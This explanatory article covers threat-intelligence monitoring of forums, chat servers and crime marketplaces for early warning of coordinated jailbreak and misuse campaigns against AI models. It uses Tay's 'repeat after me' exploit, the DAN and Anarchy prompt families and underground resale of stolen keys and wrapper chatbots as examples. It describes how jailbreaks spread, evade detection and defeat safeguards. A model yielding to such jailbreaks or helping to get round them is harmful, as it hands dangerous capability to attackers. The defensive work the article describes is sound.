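# Monitoring Outside Forums for Early Warning of Coordinated Attacks on AI Systems

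## What is a coordinated attack on an AI system, and what would count as early warning?

Forum monitoring means reading places outside an AI company's own systems, such as public forums, chat servers, code repositories and criminal marketplaces, for signs that people are about to attack its models. It is part of threat intelligence, an older branch of computer security that collects and analyses information about attackers so that defenders can act on it. Companies do some of this monitoring themselves and pay specialist firms for more. They hope to gain a few days, or even a few hours, to repair a safeguard before large numbers of people start bypassing it.

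### Tay, March 2016

The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay happened mostly in public and was over within a day. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter and several messaging services on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated the slang of an American teenager and was meant to learn from the people who talked to it. *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, puts the first tweet at 8:14 am. At around 2 pm Eastern time, somebody posted about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that anyone can read without registering. The thread collected 315 replies, and users almost immediately started adding screenshots of what they had got the bot to write. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the post linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic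 language.

At first this was mostly random provocation. Just under six hours after the first thread, a Twitter user noticed that Tay would repeat whatever followed the phrase "repeat after me". Archived posts suggest that someone on the board published instructions with a worked example about five minutes later.

*Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (The Washington Post, 2016) reports that Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets. They shut the bot down at about midnight. Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, roughly a hundred a minute. IEEE Spectrum calls the abusive share "troubling" but gives no figure.

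Microsoft first told the press only that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and that it was making adjustments. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published an apology, which said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee said that the company had built in filters and tested the bot under many conditions, and he attributed the failure to an unspecified "critical oversight".

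Calling the attack "coordinated" is convenient for a company in that position, since it moves some of the blame onto the crowd, but the word is only partly accurate. There was a thread, an invitation and a shared method. But BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes an attack that grew as people noticed that Tay could be made to write almost anything and joined in, some of them with no visible tie to the board.

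It is also unclear how much Tay learned from any of this. Many of the worst tweets were plain repetition on command, but others were not. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay produced an answer about Hitler that nobody had dictated, and The Washington Post took this as evidence that repetition did not explain everything. The difference matters to a defender because Microsoft could have ended most of the trouble by switching off one function if repetition was the cause, but that would not have undone anything Tay had learned from the abuse.

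A reader of the board would apparently have learned nothing before the launch, since the first thread came hours after it. By mid-afternoon, the reader would have known that a hostile crowd had found the bot and what the crowd wanted from it. By evening, the reader would have had the exact method, in a form that an engineer could check in under a minute.

### How people reach a model, and what stands in the way

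Tay was a public account that anyone could write to. Access to present-day models is a little more controlled. Most people use a chat website or app. Developers use a programming interface, which lets their own software exchange text with the model. Each request through the interface carries an access key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. One person can hold hundreds of accounts because they are cheap to open. Keys are also easy to copy, and anyone who steals one can use the model at the owner's expense.

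The company uses three kinds of safeguard to keep those users from getting harmful answers. It trains the model to refuse certain requests. It runs classifiers, separate models that label prompts and outputs as harmful or harmless and can stop an answer partway through. It also closes the accounts of people who break its rules.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works for most questions in a prohibited domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also require that a universal jailbreak work reliably and produce detailed, specific answers. They reason that a novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only once is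 of little use.

The same paper reports that, in automated tests, a Claude model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, so these are a developer's figures about its own product. In a separate bug bounty on an early prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got more than six questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty against the first generation of classifiers did turn up one universal jailbreak. For the version that replaced it in January 2026, the company reports that testers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, finding one serious vulnerability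 and, at that date, no universal jailbreak.

Attackers cooperate partly because they can divide this work. Seventeen hundred hours is about ten months of full-time work for one person, but one hour each for a forum of 1,700 members. Forum members are less skilled on average than paid testers, so this comparison overstates the forum's advantage. Attackers can also share what they find. Finding a jailbreak takes a lot of work, but copying one takes almost none, and a universal jailbreak is the kind most worth copying. Banning accounts does little to stop this, because it removes one user and leaves the method in circulation.

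### What makes an attack coordinated

A coordinated attack is an attempt by several people, or by one actor using many accounts, to misuse, copy, corrupt or break into an AI system with shared methods or a shared plan. The main forms are these:

- Many people use the same published jailbreak, often pasting it word for word.
- One organisation runs a fleet of accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, which is known as illicit distillation.
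- Sellers offer access that is not theirs to sell, through stolen keys, hijacked accounts or a reseller's pool of accounts.
- A group tries to reach a model that its developer has not opened to the public, as in the case of outsiders and Anthropic's Mythos.
- People feed a system material chosen to corrupt what it learns. This is data poisoning, and eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a teaching text, uses Tay as its example.

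In practice the forms overlap. For example, a fleet of accounts needs keys, which somebody has to sell. Tay fits the last form only to the extent that the bot learned from the abuse; the rest of the incident was closer to a jailbreak that many people used at once.

The definition excludes a single user who spends an evening coaxing a model into doing something forbidden. That is misuse, and it may be serious, but the user acts alone, so there is usually no outside discussion to find and the company has to detect the misuse in its own traffic.

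Fads are harder to classify. When a screenshot of a strange reply spreads on social media, thousands of curious people may try the same prompt within an hour. They don't intend to misuse anything, but because they share a method, they can look just like an attack in the company's logs. No single prompt shows whether it belongs to a fad or an attack, but the discussion around it sometimes does. People in a fad post the funny result, while people in an attack discuss what to do with the output, how to keep their accounts open and what to try when the method stops working. This is one of the better arguments for reading forums. Still, many crowds include both kinds of people, as Tay's did, and a fad can spread a working jailbreak to the few who do want to misuse it. The sensible response to a fad is probably to fix the weakness and leave the accounts alone.

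### Threat intelligence, indicators and lead time

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, reserves the term "intelligence" for information that somebody has analysed, interpreted or combined with other material to give a decision-maker the context to act. Reading a forum does not meet that definition by itself. Practitioners describe the work of producing intelligence as a cycle, which in Tay's case would have gone roughly as follows.

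1. Decide what to look for. "Is anyone organising to make our bot write abuse?" is a question that an analyst can answer. "What are people saying about us?" is not.
2. Collect. Someone saves the threads, with their times, before the board deletes them.
3. Analyse. Someone separates boasts from methods and tries the "repeat after me" command on a test copy of the bot.
4. Act. An engineer disables the function.
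5. Review. The team asks whether the warning came in time and which boards it should have been reading, and the answers change the first step of the next round.

The third step should produce an indicator, which is a specific, checkable trace of an attack. In ordinary computer security, this might be the network address of a server that controls infected machines or the subject line of a malicious email. For an AI company, it might be a prompt template, a network address or a pattern in how accounts sign up. For Johnson and colleagues, an indicator can come from an attack that is imminent, under way or already finished, so a company can have many good indicators without having had any early warning.

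Some indicators also last longer than others. In a 2014 guide, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, described a ranking of indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A file's fingerprint ranks lowest, because altering the file slightly produces a new one, and the attacker's working habits rank highest. Jailbreaks probably follow the same order, since anyone can reword a prompt in seconds but the idea that makes it work is harder to replace. ENISA also considers it bad practice to label a network address "malicious" without explanation, because an indicator needs context.

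Lead time is the interval between the time *w* when a warning becomes usable and the time *s* when the attack reaches scale, or *s* − *w*. It is negative when the warning comes late. To stop the attack before it reaches scale, the defender needs a lead time longer than it takes to check the warning and respond. Six hours is plenty of time to switch off one function, but not to complete a repair that takes a week.

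### When a warning is early and useful

Johnson and colleagues say indicators should be timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. ENISA's five criteria overlap heavily with these. For early warning, both sets mean that a warning must be true, be specific enough to act on, and arrive before the harm. The Tay case shows how easily a warning can meet the first two requirements but come too late.

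| When (Eastern time) | What someone could have warned of | True? | Specific? | Before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Bots that learn from the internet pick up abuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| About 2 pm | A hostile board has found Tay and wants it to write abuse | Yes | Partly: the aim but not the flaw | Barely |
| About 8 pm | "Repeat after me" makes Tay write anything | Yes | Yes | No |

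There was already public evidence that AI systems could learn offensive language from what people write online. The Washington Post's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* (2016) recalled that IBM's question-answering system Watson had learned to swear from Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang, and that its team then removed the material. But this evidence was too general to show engineers what to fix, and Microsoft's own experience suggested the risk was low. It had released similar bots in China and Japan and, as BuzzFeed News noted, had never seen anything like what happened to Tay.

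A warning can also be specific and early but still false. In 2016, criminals using the name of Lizard Squad, a group known for knocking gaming services offline, threatened to attack websites. The network company Cloudflare reported that they had not carried out any of the attacks. A company that prepares for every such threat wastes its staff's time, and the staff eventually stop believing new threats.

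The tests also conflict with each other. Analysis takes time, so ENISA describes a trade-off between sharing information quickly and making sure it is complete and accurate. On the day Tay was attacked, anyone who waited to learn the exact method before giving a warning would have waited until the method was already public.

Late warnings still have some value. At its average rate, Tay would have sent about 24,000 tweets between 8 pm and midnight, most of them after 8:30. Disabling the "repeat after me" function at 8:30 would have prevented the dictated tweets among those. Vague warnings are also useful if the response causes little disruption. Johnson and colleagues observe that some organisations will block activity on suspicion, while others that can't easily tolerate interruptions will only watch it more closely. The 2 pm thread was weak grounds for taking Tay offline, but good grounds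 for having two or three employees spend the afternoon trying to make the bot misbehave in the way the thread proposed. The crowd needed almost six hours to find the "repeat after me" function, and people who knew how Microsoft had built the bot might well have found it sooner.

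## Where do attackers meet, and what can an outsider see there?

The thread that set off the attack on Tay was on a board that anyone could read. People still discuss attacks on AI models in public, but also in invitation-only chat groups and on crime forums that require an account. Outsiders can learn much more in some of these places than in others, and a company that reads only the most accessible ones gets a skewed picture.

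### From public boards to marketplaces

On public boards, people tend to post the full text of a jailbreak and argue about it in the comments. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Do Anything Now*, the first systematic study of jailbreak sharing, that commenters often discuss whether the prompt works. A defender who reads such a thread gets both the method and rough evidence of whether it works.

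4chan and X (formerly Twitter) are also open to most readers, but they seem to serve more as entry points. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a firm that searches fringe platforms for signs of threats. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios thinks newcomers discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and use X for promotion. He says his view of X is "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

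Code-hosting sites such as GitHub hold collections of prompts and software that people build around them. A repository normally keeps a dated history of changes, so a reader can often see when somebody altered a method. Prompt-sharing websites are even easier to search. On FlowGPT, for example, users tagged their uploads, sometimes with "jailbreak", and had to state which model each prompt was for.

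Discord is a chat service divided into servers, which people join through invitation links. Many servers advertise their links in public directories, so joining may take only a click, but outsiders can't find a server that doesn't advertise unless they have a contact inside. Telegram, a messaging app, has public channels, private groups and automated accounts that can take orders. According to *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026), Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, or about 119,000 a day. Probably few of those were related to AI, but a list of channels worth reading probably still goes out of date quickly.

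Crime forums usually require registration and sometimes approval. The security company Sophos describes one, Exploit, as a prominent Russian-language forum that specialises in selling access. Forum members trade under false names, so they depend on reputation. An outsider with an account can read a seller's joining date, old posts and reviews. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also mentions arbitration sections, where members bring complaints against each other. Outsiders do not normally see the private messages in which buyers and sellers settle a deal.

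Marketplaces sell login details, access keys and subscriptions to "uncensored" chatbots, which supposedly refuse nothing. Some of this trade is public. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot for criminals called Kriminal that appears in Google's search results and has a public price list.

### The 2023 baseline

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two published datasets. The prompts date from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to December 2023, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks, 509 came from the websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets.

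They relied largely on the tags users had chosen, then checked a random sample of 400 prompts by hand. Three people sorted the sample independently and agreed almost perfectly.

Some forums contained far more jailbreaks per post than others. The researchers found 176 jailbreaks among 163,549 posts in the general ChatGPT forum on Reddit, or about one in 930, and 225 among 1,602 posts in the forum devoted to jailbreaking, or about one in seven. The comparison is rough, because in the general forum they looked only at posts with a jailbreak tag, but a team with few readers would still do much better to start with the specialist forum.

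To see which prompts were related, Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 with each other using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity exceeded 0.5, then used a standard algorithm for finding clusters in a network to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but each is a set of similar texts rather than a group of people, and one person could have contributed to several.

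About nine in ten of the prompt families were small, with fewer than nine prompts each. On average, a small family appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. Larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt prompts that prove effective, while the rest soon disappear. If that is right, a prompt's spread to a third or fourth site is a sign that it works.

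The best-known family of prompts, built around a character called DAN (short for "do anything now"), first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and appeared on websites an average of 23 days later.

One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues labelled "Anarchy", spread differently. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In Discord comments, members asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The study recorded this family over 159 days, from 3 April to 9 September 2023, so someone who read only Reddit would first have seen it 17 days before its last recorded appearance.

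These delays measure how much sooner a prompt appears on one site than on another. They are not lead times before an attack, because people may start using a jailbreak on the day it appears. The 23-day average also describes a pattern that was already breaking down. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks each month came from websites, and two of the newer families appeared only on FlowGPT.

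The study chose its Discord servers from the 20 largest results for "ChatGPT" in a public directory. The Anarchy prompts came from servers that an outsider could find this way, so the study probably missed more secretive groups altogether.

Many of the prompts worked. Five succeeded in at least 95% of tests on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts worked less than one time in ten. Small wording changes restored much of the best prompts' success.

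### Who takes part, and why

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 79% of those accounts shared only one. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 over 250 days. A company with little time could learn a lot by following a few dozen accounts, though accounts don't always correspond to individual people.

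These counts don't measure motive. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. Their main motives were curiosity and amusement. Their jobs ranged from senior scientist to inventory keeper at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt.

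Others were worried about the technology and wanted to show that its safeguards failed against a clever opponent. Some hoped for a job in the field or already had one, and many mentioned the attention a good example gets on social media. One interviewee's joke prompt had reached about 100,000 people.

The interviewees met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, a workplace chat service. One Slack group admitted only professional red teamers, whom companies pay to attack the companies' own systems, so outsiders can't read what these defenders discuss there.

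The sample leans towards people who have no wrongdoing to conceal. Inie and colleagues started with the people most active in public discussion and asked each to suggest others. They admit that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes, and they define the activity they studied as non-malicious. The interviews are therefore a good guide to the open part of the scene, but they can't show what share of all jailbreakers intend harm.

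Researchers sometimes publish a jailbreak because they have no better way to report it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements. Some of what a monitoring team finds on public boards may be there for this reason, and the developer would learn of it sooner and with less effort through a better reporting channel.

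Other people are just annoyed by refusals. There is less evidence about them, partly because they have no reason to explain themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" models, lists both erotic role-play and malicious code among the advertised uses. Refusals annoy criminals too. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* quotes a Russian-speaking forum user who complains that GPT models get more censored with every update and have long been unusable.

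Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that newcomers to crime forums value the social ties and sense of identity as much as the knowledge. This is one reason the researchers doubt that a jailbroken chatbot will replace the forum as a place to learn hacking. People may therefore keep talking on forums even when they could get the same answers from a chatbot.

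### What has changed since 2023

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned its jailbreaking forum, which had been the most useful public source for defenders. The forum had grown from 13,500 accounts at the time of the 2023 study to over 229,000 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. X was about to prohibit jailbreaking in its terms of service, and GitHub was removing repositories. Former members were already moving to Discord servers, where outsiders have more trouble finding them.

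Commerce has also grown. Several security firms published surveys of underground discussion in 2026, and they broadly agree that people now trade in finished tools and access to models as well as prompts. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* covers jailbreaks, uncensored models and software that automates attacks. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that users have moved from copying single prompts to building repeatable procedures for trying several models. But she also found a forum still advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023.

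Sophos found a lot of confusion among the customers. Forum members ask each other for help with basic setup, and since January 2026 more of them have been advertising for partners or employees who can run AI tools. Some members dismiss AI and tell people to rely on their own skills, while others worry that AI will take their malware-writing work.

ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a short report from June 2026, gives the clearest example of how quickly a claimed jailbreak can appear on a forum. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. A day later, a member of the Russian-language forum ReHub claimed to have got around the model's restrictions on computer-security topics, and posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. If the file worked, a company monitoring that forum could have had the method at about the same time as the criminals. ZeroFox did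 not say that it had tested the file. On Telegram, it found offers of jailbreaks for older Claude models but none for Fable 5.

All of these firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and most reveal little about how they chose their examples.

| Source | What its researchers examined | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Open Measures, through IT Brew | 4chan, Discord, Telegram and X; the article gives no sample size or dates | Offers a search service for such platforms |
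| BI.ZONE | More than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram that mention AI models or tools | Sells threat intelligence |
| Sophos | Selected posts from forums and Telegram, with no total; it did not test the sellers' claims | Sells security products and services |
| Bitsight, through Stevens | Forums, GitHub, Telegram, direct messages and marketplaces, July 2025 to July 2026; her summary gives no counts | Sells threat intelligence |
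| ZeroFox | A few posts from two forums and Telegram, up to 16 June 2026 | Sells threat intelligence and monitoring |

A selection of striking posts can show that something exists, but not how common it is. Even a large sample may not help much. *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026) reports that the Russian firm RED Security analysed over 700,000 advertisements and found that demand for AI attack tools had risen about fivefold in the year to October 2026. If demand was very low to begin with, it would still be low after that rise.

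The academic studies report more modest findings. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 16,106 listings from three crime forums by searching for the names of known uncensored models. After a second keyword filter and a manual check, 32 remained, or about one in 500. Some advertised finished applications, and the rest gave instructions for building one.

Hughes and colleagues had by far the most material, with over 100 million forum posts and chat messages from more than 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption of ordinary cybercrime. People mostly used mainstream products, often for routine programming, and beginners got more from ready-made attack scripts than from a chatbot. They also found encouraging evidence that models' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

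The paper's findings do not directly contradict the security firms, since advertisements can multiply while the effect on crime stays small. But the paper dates from March 2026, before the models that caused the excitement in June. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then. The paper's estimate of scale is still the best available for the period it covers.

### The trade in accounts and keys

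Stolen access is cheap. *Weaponized AI*, from the security firm Trellix, reproduces the price list of a forum member who buys Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to an account. The buyer offered 50 cents for a basic paid subscription with its usage allowance nearly used up, and up to $35 for the most expensive plan with plenty of its allowance left. Trellix also found a reseller who advertised access at 65% below the official price and promised to add no filters.

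Anyone who uses such an account looks like its real owner in the company's logs. Trellix points out that this leaves investigators at least one step away from the person who wrote the prompt. Resellers also sell to organisations engaged in illicit distillation.

More unusually, people now try to buy and sell the less restricted accounts that some AI companies give vetted security professionals, who need to study attacks to defend against them. ReliaQuest, which also sells security services, watched a forum discussion in which members asked how to get one. A seller then offered such accounts at $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not establish whether the accounts were real, although one member claimed to have already paid someone $500 for one.

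People who pay $600 to get around a safeguard probably can't easily defeat it for free. ReliaQuest draws a similar conclusion from the growing preference for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run them on their own computer. Forum members often accept weaker performance from these models in exchange for accounts that nobody can close. Their switch is a partial success for the company whose model they gave up, but the company can no longer observe what they do.

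### Luciferus and Trim

On 24 August 2026, Sophos found an advertisement on the forum Exploit for Luciferus, a subscription chatbot that its seller presented as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the seller had joined the forum in April and written 21 posts. The advertisement listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the service's website gave the plans different names and charged between $22 and about $47.

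The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Sophos could not confirm this and judged, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control another person's computer remotely, it supplied the code with an explanation. They did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it works.

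The other product came from a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates Trim's first post to 13 March 2026. The post was a free, detailed guide to jailbreaking Claude, and it told readers where to buy a Claude access key on the grey market for $4. Trim said the guide was meant to earn trust on a forum where Trim was still unknown. Another member confirmed the methods in a long reply.

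On 21 June, Trim came back with a finished product, an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. Trim said it combined Claude and another model with 14 conventional scanning tools and could produce a report in under ten minutes. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from the scanner.

By Maor's dates, the scanner appeared 100 days after the guide. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the first post to 31 March, which would make the gap 82 days. Anyone who read the guide on the forum in March therefore had at least 82 days to study the methods before the scanner appeared. That is a long warning by the standards of this field, although other forum members could use the guide immediately.

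Maor, who works for the network security vendor Cato Networks, calls Trim's path a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is starting to follow, but one case can't support that claim. Trim is also the main source for what the scanner could do.

### Why so many tools are not what their sellers claim

Many "criminal AIs" are wrappers: websites or automated accounts that pass the customer's question to someone else's model along with hidden instructions. The pattern goes back to WormGPT, which appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Its creator shut it down after a journalist revealed his identity, but others kept using the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later products sold as WormGPT. Cato Networks found that one was a wrapper around Grok, a model from Elon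 Musk's company xAI, and the other used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

Kriminal, the chatbot with the public price list, is similar. Its operators denied that it was a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's model. The security firm ThreatDown found Grok named in the site's code, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. Todd rightly gives this evidence more weight than the evidence that the site used Claude, which came only from the code.

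Some products barely work. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined leaked source code from a "hacker AI" and found an ordinary Mistral model with instructions to pose as an unrestricted one. It summarised public articles about computer security but lacked the advertised automatic scanning and virus-writing functions. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

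This is mostly because training a capable model takes expertise, data and a great deal of computing power, while writing a page of hidden instructions takes an afternoon. One operator who claimed to have trained a model from scratch charged $8 a month, a price that makes the claim unlikely. Customers often can't tell a newly trained model from an existing one with hidden instructions, since they use these services because they lack the skill to do the work themselves. Forum arbitration may help a buyer who never received a login, but it is less useful to one who doesn't know which model is answering.

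The number of advertisements in these markets is a poor measure of danger. It is more useful for a company watching them to know which model a new service runs on. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise a Grok wrapper's hidden instructions in its own traffic and cancel the keys, though he expected the sellers to adapt. Mistral cannot do this with Mixtral, because anyone can run a copy on their own machine.

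## How does a forum post become a usable warning?

A member of the Russian-language forum ReHub posted a jailbreak file for Fable 5 on 10 June 2026. The post alone gave Anthropic little to act on. An engineer would also have needed to know whether the file worked, on which questions, how good the answers were, and how many other people could get the file. Monitoring teams work through these questions in stages, discarding most of what they collect.

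Two published systems show the stages in some detail. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that gathers jailbreaks from online communities and tries them on commercial models. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains how staff at Cisco, the network equipment company, update the defences that screen prompts to its customers' AI applications.

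### Choosing questions and sources

Cisco's team begins with a list of what it most wants to find out, which analysts call priority intelligence requirements. The list gives a priority score to each model that attackers may target and each technique they may use. A leading model scores high because attackers gain more from breaking it. The team can also add entries that expire after 30, 60 or 90 days, which would suit the weeks around a new model's release.

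Each night, Cisco's software searches new research papers, security blogs, vulnerability databases and reports from threat intelligence firms. Swanda and colleagues also mention "closed sources" but name no crime forum, so their paper is better evidence of how to process a report than of how to watch attackers.

Gasmi and colleagues got closer to the attackers by monitoring Reddit, GitHub, public Discord servers, X and some security forums from January to May 2025. Oddly, their three Reddit forums were general ones about ChatGPT, prompt writing and running models at home. They left out the forum devoted to jailbreaking, which still existed then and had a far higher share of jailbreaks.

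Any list of sources goes out of date. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) notes that valuable discussion is moving from open forums to private spaces as users become more aware of large-scale data collection.

### Collecting posts and removing copies

PrompTrend's software checked each platform every hour, while Cisco's runs once a night. With a nightly run, a post that appears just after collection can go unseen for almost a day, which is longer than Tay was available to the public.

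Many posts also need translating, because much of the trade is in Russian. A rough machine translation is usually enough to decide whether a post matters, but the team has to keep the original, because a translated jailbreak is a different prompt and may not behave the same way. Cisco translates its stored prompts into several languages to widen its detectors' coverage. PrompTrend collected only English material.

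The next step is to remove near-duplicates. The 2023 study of jailbreak sharing compared prompts character by character, which misses thoroughly reworded copies. PrompTrend compared meanings instead. It used software to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its content, then scored how similar two lists were, with 1 for a perfect match. Prompts that scored above 0.85 were treated as duplicates. Of the 352 initial candidates, the software could read 312, and removing duplicates left 198.

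A team should still count the copies it removes, since a prompt's spread is a sign that it works.

### Sorting posts when almost none of them matter

PrompTrend sorted posts in two stages. It first used a list of 127 terms to pick out posts that might be relevant, then used a language model to check whether each one described a real weakness. According to the paper, this reduced about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and 2,800 unique vulnerabilities. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the 198 prompts left at the end of the five-month study, and Gasmi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

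Sorting is difficult mainly because the base rate, the share of all posts that are real threats, is so low. Suppose, for illustration, that a team collects 100,000 posts a month, and 20 of them describe a working attack. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore finds 19 of the 20 attacks but also flags about 1,000 harmless posts, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, to find those 19.

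Even a 1% error rate may be optimistic. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with Microsoft analysts who had sorted 488 articles about security incidents. The models found between 91% and 100% of the articles the analysts considered worth pursuing, but only 27% to 40% of the models' selections were correct. Those figures imply that the models wrongly accepted between a third and two-thirds of the articles the analysts had rejected. That error rate would have to be at least 35 times lower to reach 1%. A current system reading forums should do better than these models, because they were of the GPT-4o generation and the rejected articles were probably harder to dismiss than ordinary forum chatter.

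Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, used GPT-4.1 to label about 121,000 opening posts from Nulled, a crime forum whose database had leaked. About a quarter were explicitly about crime, but about 40% were "grey", meaning they might or might not have been innocent. The model was right 83% of the time on 100 posts that the researchers had labelled by hand. Its answers agreed 95% of the time when they repeated the labelling on a sample, so running it again would probably not correct most of its mistakes.

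The poster's record helps to decide which alerts to check first. Cisco builds this into its priority score:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

Here T is the priority of the technique, M the priority of the models affected, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. The score runs from 0 to 5. A report with top marks on the other three factors would score 5 if its source were fully credible and 3.3 if its source had no credibility. That discount is sensible for an unknown account, but the report still deserves attention, since newcomers such as Trim sometimes post real methods to build a reputation. A company that tests claims can also record how many of each account's earlier methods worked, which would be a better record than the forum's own reviews.

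### Testing the claim

To test a claim, an engineer extracts the prompt from the post, combines it with a set of forbidden questions and runs it on a test copy of the current model with all safeguards on. Because there may be thousands of answers, another model, known as a judge, usually classifies each one as a success or failure.

Automated judges vary widely in accuracy. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. The best one splits a forbidden question into parts and scores how well the answer covers each part. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models used as judges recognised between 6% and 65% of successful attacks. A company using one of the worse judges would discard most of the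 successful attacks it found.

The table continues the illustrative example, with a judge that recognises 95% of successes and wrongly confirms 5% of failures.

| Stage | Working attacks left | False alarms left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| After the classifier | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| After a test with one question | 18 | about 50 | about 26% |
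| After a test with ten questions, at least three of which must succeed | 19 | about 12 | about 61% |

The last row assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because a judge that misreads one style of answer is likely to misread it again. The rule of three successes would also discard a jailbreak that works for only one or two questions, even though sometimes one of those is the dangerous question. Franco (2026) dealt with unreliable judges differently in a test of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, counting an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it.

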